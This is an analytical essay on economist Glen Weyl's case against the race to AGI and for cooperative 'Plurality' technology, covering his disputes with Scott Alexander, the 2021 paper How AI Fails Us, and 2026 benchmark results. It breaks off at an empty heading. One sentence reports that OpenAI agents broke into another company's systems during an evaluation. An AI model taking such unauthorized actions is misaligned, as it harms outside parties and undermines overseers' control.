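# Glen Weyl's case against the race to AGI and for technology that helps people cooperate

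## Who Glen Weyl is and why he distrusts rule by experts

Glen Weyl, an American economist at Microsoft Research, argues that the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) have picked the wrong goal. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Weyl wants the money and talent behind the AGI race to go to technology that helps people work together across their differences. He calls this program Plurality. Society already has superintelligences in its religions, corporations, markets and democracies, according to the abstract of his Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025).

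Weyl came to this view as a specialist in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result. He grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and was first a socialist activist and then a devotee of Ayn Rand, according to *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. After a doctorate in economics at Princeton, he spent three years at Harvard and three at the University of Chicago, then joined Microsoft. He now leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a group at Microsoft Research, according to the company's biography page, *E. Glen Weyl*. He also chairs the Plurality Institute, which he co-founded, and founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes experiments with new voting and property systems.

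His employer has paid for a good deal of what he criticizes. AGI is the stated goal of OpenAI, and Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid in $11.6 billion of it by the end of September 2025, according to a company filing that Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes. Announcing new terms in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) still described itself as a "major shareholder". In its annual report for the year to June, Microsoft (2026) put the boost to net income from its OpenAI investments at $5.0 billion. So Weyl argues against a bet that has paid his own company well. (Microsoft also sells software for working together, so his alternative would hardly ruin it.)

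### A designer's second thoughts

*Radical Markets*, the 2018 book Weyl wrote with the legal scholar Eric Posner, proposes ambitious uses of mechanism design. Under one proposal, owners would name a price for what they own, pay tax on that price, and have to sell to anyone who offered it. Another would let individual citizens sponsor migrants' visas. The best known is quadratic voting, which gives each citizen an equal budget of "voice credits" to spread over many issues. Casting *v* votes on one issue takes *v*² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. The number of credits needed for each further vote rises roughly in proportion to the number of votes already bought, so a rational voter stops at a number that reflects how much she cares. Suppose 51 people mildly favor a proposal and spend 1 credit each, while 49 people hate it and spend 9 each. The proposal would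 pass by 51 to 49 in an ordinary ballot but lose by 147 to 51 under quadratic voting, because each opponent casts three votes.

Two years later, in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) criticized the book himself. He wrote that the square-root rule treats voters as separate atoms, which people are not. One person who spends 100 credits gets 10 votes, while a hundred people who spend 1 credit each get 100 votes in total. The designer wants this result if the hundred are strangers with independent stakes, but if they belong to one tight clique, the clique controls the outcome. Weyl traced the fault to a standard assumption of the field, "quasi-linear utility", under which each participant cares only about the outcome and her own money. Couples, co-workers and neighbors care about each other's money too. He credited critics with spotting the problem and said he knew of no large-scale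 harm from experiments with the book's ideas.

This is decent evidence for the suspicion of experts that had become his theme by then, because two very capable designers left out something that most people know about social life. But he proposed to fix this with a better mechanism, one that takes social relationships as an input.

### The complaint about rationalists

Weyl first voiced that suspicion at length in the February 2019 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He criticized two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community grew up around a blog by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky and values explicit, often quantitative reasoning. Effective altruism applies similar methods to charity and careers. Weyl said that rationalists talk mainly to people who already share their methods, which cuts them off from most useful knowledge.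 He compared them to a club of Esperanto speakers who spend their time complaining that nobody else speaks it. He also thought the habit was politically dangerous, because people who believe that only a few can see the truth may come to think that the few should rule. He said, without giving figures, that a large number of rationalists had drifted toward neoreaction, an openly anti-democratic politics. Wiblin, who counted himself part of an unusually well-informed elite, answered that nothing appalled him more than neoreactionary politics.

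Weyl described effective altruists, in what he said was a caricature, as people who get money somehow, work out what reason requires, and impose it without hearing much from those affected. He objected in particular to the advice to take a high-paying job, whatever the job does, and give the money away. Wiblin conceded that 80,000 Hours had been too keen on this advice at first, but said it had spent years correcting the impression this gave.

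Wiblin asked Weyl whether he wanted power spread out on principle or because ordinary people hold information that experts lack. Weyl chose the second reason, which makes his case an empirical one that could be true in some fields and false in others. He then named a field where it is weaker, saying that work on preventing global catastrophes was "a little bit better" because there probably isn't much local knowledge about such rare events. Many people who worry about AGI would count it among those catastrophes.

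### The argument of 2019

Weyl (2019) made his full case that August in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. He used "technocracy" to mean the view that most of governance should be left to experts whom institutions select for their training in formal methods, and who use those methods to "optimize" social outcomes. These experts design systems for others with little input from the people affected. They take a broad goal like welfare, turn it into something measurable like gross domestic product, and try to increase it. The public may judge the final result, but until then it can express its views only through channels the experts built, such as votes, bets and likes.

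Weyl's objection to rule by experts begins with the models they design. A model has to leave things out to be useful, and no designer can know in advance which omissions will matter. Designers come from a small and unusual social class, so they tend to miss whatever doesn't affect people like themselves. If outsiders can comment only on outcomes, nobody hears about a flaw until it has caused a disaster. Each generation of experts fixes the last generation's mistake and assumes that it has fixed the general problem. Weyl also observes that experts argue with each other in seminars, papers and long conversations, and would never settle a technical question by counting likes, because they already know how little information such limited feedback conveys.

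He supports this with history:

- In the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, Soviet planners seized grain past the point of survival. Weyl says they did not intend mass death (historians dispute this) but took early warnings for nationalist sabotage and often punished the people who brought them.
- Robert Moses in New York, the followers of Le Corbusier, and Oscar Niemeyer in Brasilia designed city districts that looked rational from above and, in Weyl's account, destroyed or never had the street life that makes a city safe.
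- Economists of the 1960s and 1970s steered by the Phillips curve, a historical link between unemployment and inflation. The link broke down when governments leaned on it, an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize a system to raise it.
- After communism, a handful of advisers from Harvard helped design rapid privatization in Eastern Europe with hardly any public consultation, and oligarchs took much of the gain.

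His more recent examples are the 2008 financial crisis, Facebook's pursuit of engagement while its platform contributed to mass killing in Myanmar, and the radio spectrum auctions that economists designed.

He asks designers to balance three qualities. *Optimality* is how well a system performs inside its own model. *Fidelity* is how much of the real world the model captures. *Legibility* is how well outsiders can understand the system, and so criticize it, reuse it or recombine it. These qualities conflict, since a truer model is usually more complicated. He says technocrats pursue optimality, accept some fidelity and ignore legibility. "Design in a democratic spirit" means accepting small losses of legibility that people can soon repair, in return for large gains in fidelity or optimality. His examples are property websites with posted prices, rather than complex spectrum auctions, and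 a cheap blister pack that shows whether patients are taking their medicine, rather than costly surveillance. He admits that there is no formula for legibility. One proposed definition of an "obvious" mechanism would make chess obvious and an ordinary conversation extremely complicated. This leaves designers with no way to tell when a system is legible enough.

Weyl also applies the argument to AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. He likens it to a "genius dictator alignment problem". Anyone who asks how to make a brilliant dictator benevolent has already accepted that there will be a dictator, while most democrats would rather build institutions that stop anyone from holding so much power.

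### Bad experts or unchecked rulers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known rationalist blogger, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021) that Weyl's historical examples do not fit his definition of technocracy. He pointed out that Robert Moses had no formal training in planning, that nobody picked the Soviet leadership on merit, and that Niemeyer followed an aesthetic rather than building a planned village and a control village to see which worked better. Alexander thought Weyl was using "technocracy" to cover five separate questions: whether order comes from above or grows from below, whether fixed rules or human judgment decide, how democratic the government is, how much weight expert opinion gets against popular opinion, and whether anyone consults the people affected.

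He is largely right about this. By Weyl's own account, the famine ran out of control because officials punished people for reporting bad news. That is a fault of unaccountable power, and agronomists free to publish what they saw would have helped. The Phillips curve does involve experts in Weyl's sense, but so does its correction, since two formal economists, Robert Lucas and Christopher Sims, did much to expose the flaw. Privatization fits the definition best. Yet Poland, which Weyl names alongside Russia, became one of Europe's fastest-growing economies, so "shock therapy" alone can't explain what went wrong in Russia.

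In his published answer, in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl objected that he had not relied only on the familiar examples, and Alexander later conceded that he had been unfair about this. The spectrum auctions are better evidence. Their designers were highly trained economists using formal models, which Weyl says assumed that bidders would not coordinate. Some bidders did, and profited, while the complexity of the experts' rules kept outsiders from objecting. Weyl, one of the whistleblowers, was also a mechanism designer, which is a little awkward for his theory.

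Alexander also offered cases where experts overrode the public and did well, among them compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the interstate highways and Covid lockdowns. Weyl replied that desegregation followed decades of community activism, which seems fair, since the courts overruled local majorities at the request of the families whom segregation harmed. On Covid he pointed to Taiwan, which he said had performed best, and to its digital minister Audrey Tang, who had left Silicon Valley repelled by the rationalists there. Taiwan is weaker evidence than he wants, because it also had an epidemiologist as vice-president when the virus arrived and a strong central command for epidemics. Another critic, in a forum post titled *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, objected that Weyl had helped write a Covid roadmap at Harvard, which the critic considered much worse than Tang's response. Weyl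 did not contest vaccination, which remains a good example of a case where public protest carried little useful information.

The most interesting disagreement is about formal rules, which Alexander values because they limit people's discretion. A short algorithm that draws compact voting districts can favor one party only slightly, while a committee of partisans can favor their own party as much as they like. American universities moved from exam scores to "holistic" admissions in the 1920s to keep Jews out. He cites research in which a simple formula diagnosed psychosis more accurately than doctors did, and usually more accurately than doctors who used the formula as an aid. He also says that when San Francisco planners consult the neighbors, the neighbors oppose building anything.

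Weyl answered that he designs mechanisms for a living and had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. He objected to adopting mechanisms without first arguing for them in public, in terms that people outside the discipline accept. To him, "mechanism" is a name one group gives its own way of reasoning to make it look uniquely unbiased. This does not answer the examples. Anyone can inspect a districting rule, so it is more legible, in Weyl's own sense, than a committee's intuition. The two positions are compatible if formal rules work best where people agree on what counts as a right answer, as with a diagnosis, and open argument works best where they don't, though neither man quite says so. Weyl also did not answer Alexander's practical question about what exactly a drug regulator with a plan for cigarettes should do to get democratic feedback.

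Weyl admitted "serious limits" to his research on the rationalists and said Alexander had corrected him on many points, though he thought parts of the response confirmed his worries. He did not address the most damaging point. His essay, which appeared a few months before Covid, had listed biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" risks that effective altruists fussed over. Open Philanthropy, the movement's leading funder, had by then spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

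The two barely argued about AI. Alexander thought it "kinder to everyone involved" to skip that passage, so the dictator analogy went unchallenged. But spreading power across many institutions would not make any one institution's AI do what its users intend, so somebody would still have to work on alignment. The analogy does support a narrower claim, that a perfectly obedient AI in the hands of a few people would still be a political danger. In his reply, Weyl promised a fuller treatment in a paper he was writing with the researcher Divya Siddarth, and *How AI Fails Us* appeared under both their names at the end of 2021.

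## The 2021 argument that AGI is the wrong goal

Weyl had already written about AI with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in the 2020 Wired essay *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*. In December 2021 he and six co-authors published a Harvard discussion paper. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the leading laboratories were spending heavily on the wrong kind of machine. His co-authors were Divya Siddarth, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen, the sociologist James Evans, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, and Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI. Weyl and two of the others worked with Microsoft. The group wrote that they disagreed about many things, so although Weyl signed the claims below, he may not have put them this way alone.

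### What the authors opposed

The authors criticized what they called "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading laboratories then funded and pursued it. The the term is modeled on "actually existing socialism", which distinguishes socialism as governments practiced it from socialism in theory. They objected to the plan to surpass human abilities as fast as possible, but not to techniques such as deep neural networks, which they thought useful for making people more capable.

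They gave two reasons for not simply attacking AGI. The term refers to an end state, and they wanted to criticize what laboratories were already doing with money, labor and computers. Many of them also thought AGI was too poorly defined to oppose, and feared that attacking it would make it look like a sensible aim.

Pursuing AGI can be dangerous even if the term is ill-defined. A vague goal can still affect who gets billions of dollars, and a system can do harm whether or not anyone agrees that it counts as AGI. But if nobody can say what AGI is, nobody can rule out that the next few systems will be hard to control, and the joint paper treats that fear mostly as part of the ideology it opposes. Scott Alexander had made a similar complaint about Acemoglu that July, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Acemoglu had listed the harms that AI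 was already doing and concluded, in a newspaper article, that people should stop worrying about superintelligence. Alexander answered that this was like dismissing the risk of famine from climate change later because there are hurricanes today. The joint paper is more careful than the article, and counts safety researchers as partial allies.

The authors based their description of "actually existing AI" on the stated aims of three laboratories. OpenAI wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Yann LeCun, the founder of Facebook AI Research, wanted "human-level AI". The authors found three commitments in these aims: competition with humans, autonomy (machines that work without human input or oversight) and centralization, in which a small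 group of engineers comes to direct much capital and many decisions. None of the statements mentions centralization, which the authors presented as a practical consequence of the other two commitments.

The reading is a little strained, and the authors admit that Hassabis's slogan refers only indirectly to beating humans and that LeCun's contains little about autonomy. A bigger problem is that the laboratories were also building things the authors liked. They praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it does something people do badly and so helps medical researchers. They also approve of Copilot, a programming assistant that came out of OpenAI's work. So two of the three laboratories had made tools that help people despite having an AGI mission.

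### Competing with people

The case against competition rests on a model of work that Acemoglu developed with another economist, Pascual Restrepo. In what they call displacement, a machine takes over a task and workers' share of the income from production falls. In reinstatement, technology creates a new task that people do better than machines, and workers' share rises. Accounting software, for example, displaces bookkeepers but may also create jobs for analysts who use the figures it produces.

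From 1947 to 1987, displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the United States, and labor's share held steady. Then displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed and labor's share fell, faster after 2000. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. They also say that labor productivity growth in the 45 years before they wrote was half that of the preceding period, and that it halved again from the late 1990s. They say this second drop, from 2.8% to 1.3%, affected all but one member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

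These figures support a worry about automation, but they are little evidence about AGI laboratories, which hardly existed for most of the period. The authors concede that the automation behind the figures didn't use what people now call AI. They connect the two through industrial robotics, which they trace to the AI research of the 1980s. They also list other causes, including monopoly power, weaker regulation and restrictive zoning, and say that economists increasingly rank automation first. The main evidence for that ranking comes from one of the seven authors. Their dates are also inconsistent, since they put the reversal in the mid-1970s while their own data show a balance until 1987.

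If machines were replacing workers faster, productivity should also have grown faster, but it didn't. The paper's seventh footnote offers an explanation by analogy with the "uncanny valley", the point at which an almost lifelike robot becomes unpleasant to look at. A machine far below human level at a task replaces nobody, and one far above it brings large gains. Near human level, firms replace workers with machines that are barely better, so the gain is small and the workers still lose out. By this reasoning, laboratories that aim for human-level performance would be choosing the least productive target.

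In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $30 an hour, and her next best job would pay $20 and be worth $20 to the economy. The $10 gap is the kind of market imperfection the footnote assumes. For instance, her employer might pay extra to keep staff loyal. If a machine can do an equally good hour's work for less than $30, the firm switches to it.

| Machine's cost for an hour's work | Firm's saving | Worker's loss | Net effect on society |
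|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (firm keeps the worker) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $28 | $2 | $10 | −$8 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $5 | $25 | $10 | +$15 |

When the machine's cost falls from $40 to $28 an hour, society becomes $8 an hour poorer, because the firm ignores what the worker loses. A further fall to $5 makes society $23 an hour richer. So the footnote is right, given its assumption about wages, that the machine does most harm when it is only just good enough to replace the worker. But this is an argument against stopping near human level, which the laboratories never planned to do. A technology that gets cheaper every year eventually moves past the range where it does harm.

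The footnote also claims that a machine far above human level does not substitute much for human labor. This is wrong in the example, where the worker also loses her job to the $5 machine. The claim holds for AlphaFold, because few people made a living by predicting protein shapes by hand, but not for an AI that writes better advertisements than copywriters do.

A stronger version of the argument concerns AI that becomes good at everything at once. Suppose the worker's old wage is still $30 an hour, but her next best job is now worth only $4. She loses $26 an hour when the firm switches, and even the $5 machine leaves society $1 an hour worse off. Where the net effect is positive, she still benefits only if somebody passes part of the gain on to her. The authors doubt promises of later redistribution, such as a universal basic income, because the people making them were doing little to share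 wealth or power in the systems they were building.

Recent evidence from freelance work shows signs of both displacement and reinstatement. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Price became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, job history and client ratings became worse ones. These changes look like displacement, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects, which looks like reinstatement. Both companies benefit from that finding, and bigger budgets on some projects don't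 necessarily help the people who lost work on others.

The authors also object to competition for reasons unrelated to wages. What counts as economically valuable changes with technology, so people who build a machine to do today's valued work are assuming that the economy already values the right things. Matching humans is also an odd test of a tool's usefulness, since video conferencing helps people a great deal without imitating any human ability. And a machine can pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, if the person or the judge gets duller.

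### Intelligence as something social

The authors think the goal of autonomy rests on a mistake about intelligence. Most definitions of intelligence come down to solving problems and making plans, which the authors say societies and cultures do more than individuals. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned. The authors also reject the idea of a single ability that works equally well on every problem. The Church-Turing thesis, a basic principle of computer science, implies that one general machine can compute whatever any other machine can if it has unlimited time, but a specialized design may do far better under a deadline.

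The tenth footnote turns this into an argument about computing power. Even writing down a complicated goal can take more memory than exists. The authors' example is a student's preferences over course schedules for one semester, which they say would overflow all the computers on the planet. With 300 courses there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a fully flexible list of preferences needs a number for each. (A student who must take exactly five courses has only about 20 billion options, which would fit on a laptop, so the example requires much more freedom of choice than most students have.) Since no system can fully optimize an ambitious goal, computing power is always scarce, and a system should spend effort on reaching any useful computing power elsewhere, in people or in other machines. For most ambitious goals, communication is therefore better than autonomy.

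That is a good argument for communication, but it doesn't show that the communication has to be with people. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI agents produced better freelance work when a second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would. Weyl and his coauthors anticipated such arrangements and objected that machines that cooperate only with each other miss what the rest of society could add. This is true as long as people can add enough to justify asking them, so the argument gets weaker as machines improve.

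They also say that autonomy makes Goodhart's law a bigger problem. A system that pursues an ambitious goal alone, with few limits on its time or methods, is the most able to raise its score in ways that nobody wanted. The extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The authors find it odd that people who fear such machines still want to build powerful autonomous systems, and would themselves prefer limited systems that interact with people at many points. They credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to stay unsure of their goals and keep checking with humans, and note that every check makes a machine less autonomous.

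Some critics blame capitalism rather than optimization for social media's harms. The authors reply that clicks and engagement don't even measure how much profit a user brings in over the years, and that companies pursue them because they are easy to count. This is a fair point, but it also shows that organizations full of people can adopt a bad measure. Close contact with people reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

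### A few engineers and a lot of capital

The authors argue that competition and autonomy lead to centralization. If a laboratory judges a machine by the intelligence it shows on its own, every outside helper makes the achievement less impressive, so the laboratory puts as many resources as it can inside the machine and involves as few people as possible. They say that Microsoft, through OpenAI, invested $1 billion in a single year in GPT-3, an early large language model developed by a staff of about 150, or nearly $7 million per employee. Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the number of employees at Gosplan, the state planning agency, gives roughly the same ratio.

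The comparison with Gosplan, which planned a whole economy, proves little. A ten-person investment fund with $1 billion directs $100 million per person, but nobody calls it central planning, because its clients can leave and it doesn't give orders to anyone outside the fund.

Centralization doesn't follow from the other two commitments either. The cost of computing explains more of it. The authors report that the computing power behind the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and a company that wanted a giant model only to assist people would have faced the same costs. Autonomous AI can also become widely available. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight model, which outsiders can download and run, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or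 seven months earlier. Half a year's lead may matter a lot, and few organizations can afford to train any of these models. The worry about concentrated power is therefore reasonable, but it follows from the cost of computing rather than from any view of what intelligence is.

The authors finish this part by rewriting OpenAI's and DeepMind's mission statements. OpenAI now wants "universal central planning" to benefit all of humanity, and DeepMind wants to solve central planning and let the planners decide how to solve everything else. The joke works only for readers who already accept that autonomy leads to central control.

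They use the same reasoning to call the AI race between the West and China a false one. They argue that such a race settles the ideological question in advance, because whoever wins will have moved money and decisions from the majority to a technical elite, and that both sides will cut corners on safety, ethics and privacy. Westerners rightly criticize China's social credit system, but Western companies already use opaque software to decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance, often with little chance of appeal. The authors add that American enthusiasts for AI have long used fear of foreigners to raise money, going back to Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982.

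The argument is a useful reminder that beating China wouldn't by itself protect democracy. But it takes the centralizing effect of AI for granted, and it leaves out the difference between a company that courts and voters can restrain and one that they can't. It also doesn't answer a government's practical fear of falling behind. If a rival's AI could break into power grids or guide better weapons, a country that dropped out of the race would be exposed even if it was right about the social harms.

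### The argument after five years

The paper has aged worst in its doubt that the laboratories' approach would work. It said the dominant path "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity" and that the commitment to autonomy reflected a fundamental misunderstanding of intelligence. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, is a good test of this because AI agents have to complete whole freelance projects that real clients paid for. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The index has 240 projects, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best agent managed 2.5% of them in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by the following summer, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing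 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name with helping to solve long-standing ones. Anthropic reported that its new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the idea of general, autonomous machines rests on a misunderstanding. A defender could answer that language models learn from what millions of people have written, so their abilities come from a collective memory, much as the authors said intelligence does. That fairly explains where the abilities come from, but the same models now do long projects without help, which the authors gave readers little reason to expect.

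People still do a lot of work better than AI does. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged the new Fable "almost" there. It designed a plausible small business for him, but he doubted that it could run one on its own. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two strongest models fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees.

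The freelance projects, worth about $600 each on average, also give a rough idea of how fast AI can cross the valley described in the seventh footnote. The testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, so at a success rate of 15.8% each acceptable result could cost as much as $950. At 41.3% and the same limit, it would be about $360. These figures leave out the cost of checking the work, and Anthropic may have used a different limit. Still, they suggest that AI could go from too expensive to much cheaper than a professional within months, which gives workers little time to adjust. The index also illustrates the authors' complaint about what the field measures, since it scores how well AI does without a person, not how much better a person does with AI.

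In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. This supports the warning that autonomous systems may pursue a goal in harmful ways, though alignment researchers had given the same warning. The break-in is not evidence that such systems must concentrate power.

### The north-star paper of 2025

Sixteen other researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference, argued that the goal makes for bad research. They described six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

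- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word for different goals and think they agree.
- *Supercharging bad science*: vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can refute.
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers present a definition of intelligence as purely technical when it contains a judgment about which abilities are worth having.
- *Goal lottery*: luck or money, rather than merit, decides which goals win.
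- *Generality debt*: researchers appeal to a tool's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for.
- *Normalized exclusion*: affected communities and other disciplines get no say in the goals.

Their best example is OpenAI's use of the term. The company publicly defined AGI by what machines can do, but its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to press reports from December 2024.

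Like Siddarth and colleagues, they want many goals instead of one, and a wider group of people to choose them. But they don't draw on labor economics or Soviet planning, and their argument doesn't require intelligence to be social. This makes the argument easier to defend but also narrower, because a laboratory could adopt precise goals, run careful experiments and still build machines that put people out of work.

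The results of 2026 also count against part of the argument. The laboratories made rapid progress despite their vague ambition, probably because their engineers spend their days on specific tasks like fixing software. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered the reply that the field just needs a better definition of AGI, and conceded that they couldn't rule this out. They answered that the term now carries so much hype that careful definitions won't help much. They also oppose having a single vision for the whole field, which they think is why people want AGI as a goal. If researchers must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. They point out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, but those work for a particular tool and group of users, and somebody still has to decide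 which tools to build.

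## Three visions of technology and the call to invest in cooperation, 2022 to 2024

Two months after *How AI Fails Us* came out, Weyl (2022) compared the AGI program with two rival visions of the future, one of them his own, in *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*. He took his labels for the three from the strategy game *Civilization VI*, in which players choose among three future forms of government. He said he had tried to describe each camp as its members see themselves, but that it would be clear which one was his. A week earlier he had published a kind of mission statement for his own camp.

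| Camp | What it expects from technology | Where authority lies | Some of the people Weyl names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Technocracy | AGI ends scarcity and most people's need to work, and its risks are mainly technical problems | Humanity as a whole, or existing nation states | Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, Scott Alexander |
| Corporate Libertarianism | Cryptography and markets free individuals from bureaucracy and collective control | Individuals, businesses and tightly aligned communities | Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Balaji Srinivasan, Curtis Yarvin |
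| Digital Democracy, or Plurality | Digital tools help diverse communities live and work together | Overlapping social groups, old and new | Audrey Tang, Jaron Lanier, Danielle Allen, Weyl himself |

Weyl used the scheme again in *Plurality*, the 2024 book he wrote with Tang and a community of contributors. In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, they shorten the first two names to Technocracy and Libertarianism and blame the two ideologies for much of what has gone wrong since the 1970s. They argue that AI has strengthened central control, that cryptocurrencies have encouraged speculation and division, and that democracy has to survive in the narrow space between these extremes.

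The scheme fits ideas better than it fits countries. In 2022 Weyl cited Singapore and South Korea as model cases of technocracy, but in Plurality's *The Lost Dao* he and his co-authors list both among countries that have excelled at elements of Plurality.

It also groups people who want opposite things. Altman runs OpenAI, which exists to build AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Weyl listed beside OpenAI. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and MIRI has since campaigned for an international agreement to stop them. The grouping was more reasonable in early 2022, when MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment. But Weyl's technocrats want AGI quickly and expect technical solutions to its dangers, and Yudkowsky now does neither. He is closer to Weyl than to Altman on whether laboratories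 should race to AGI.

The two men still agree that machines can surpass people at nearly everything, and that little else in politics matters as much. A worldwide halt would also need governments strong enough to find and close data centers, which fits Weyl's entry for where technocrats place authority. So the technocrat label is a fair guide to what someone believes about machines, but not to whether they would fund a laboratory or shut it down. The 2024 list of leading technocrats is more consistent, naming Altman, the investor Reid Hoffman and, "until recently", Elon Musk. The book also counts misaligned AI among possible catastrophes, as MIRI does.

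### A friendly critic

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reviewed the book at length that August. He had invented a funding method with Weyl and contributed an example to the book, so he isn't an independent judge. Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, liked the attempt to organize a movement around a principle, and he expects such a movement to outlast those built on a leader or a single task. He also liked the idea of designing institutions around the connections between people as well as around individuals. One of his examples is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that screens incoming messages for scams and lets users turn each filter on or off depending on whether they trust it.

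But he thought "the Plurality vibe" sometimes covered ideas that have little to do with each other. For example, someone can believe that voting rules should give less weight to people who always vote together, and also that great works come from a single author. He thought the book's hopes for the next decade, such as 10% more economic output from better workplaces and two more decades of life from better health, were good but small compared with the radically better future he wants. He also found that the book describes gains from combining more perspectives but has no notion of some ideas being better than others. To fix this, he suggests adding prediction markets, where people bet on future events and those with bad judgment lose money.

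Buterin also noticed that the philosophy can support opposite conclusions. It values groups that differ from the dominant ones, so a reader who thinks governments are all alike might welcome billionaires for adding variety, while one who thinks the same of billionaires might welcome active governments. He concluded that Plurality works best as an "intuition pump", a source of ideas to use alongside other beliefs. That is a weakness in a program seeking funding, because funders have to choose between projects.

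Buterin raised one problem that bears directly on AGI. If growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes a large one, and eventually one company or country overtakes everybody else. He thinks Plurality can prevent this through democratic funding of shared goods and through property rules that let whoever builds something very powerful own only part of it. But somebody would have to enforce those rules against whoever was ahead, and that gets harder as the lead grows.

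### Why funding matters

Weyl and Tang begin their case for shifting investment by claiming that technology has no fixed direction. Some things are easier to build than others, but societies choose among many possible paths by what they pay for. Plurality supports this with figures up to about 2023. In most rich democracies, public spending on research and development had fallen as a share of GDP while business spending grew. Private investment in technology had gone heavily into AI and cryptocurrency ventures. Like the 2021 paper, the book also cites the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1970s.

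American research funding has indeed shifted from government to business. According to *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (Pethokoukis, 2025), the government spent about 2% of GDP on research in the 1960s and business about 1%, and those shares have since switched. Total spending is slightly higher than it was then, so the main change is in who decides how the money is spent. Private spending has also grown enormously since the book came out. According to figures Fortune reported in October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI data centers.

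The productivity figures are weaker evidence. Weyl and Tang praise the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone for making people more capable, and say that none of them fits the technocratic or the libertarian story. Yet these technologies spread during the decades of slow growth. They blame the slowdown partly on automation, but if the period's main inventions were the kind Weyl and Tang favor, building the wrong things can't fully explain the slowdown.

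Public money doesn't guarantee a different direction either. Altman and Musk have said they first looked for government funding for OpenAI and turned to private investors after repeated refusals. If a government had agreed, taxpayers would have paid for the AGI program.

### The precedent of the internet

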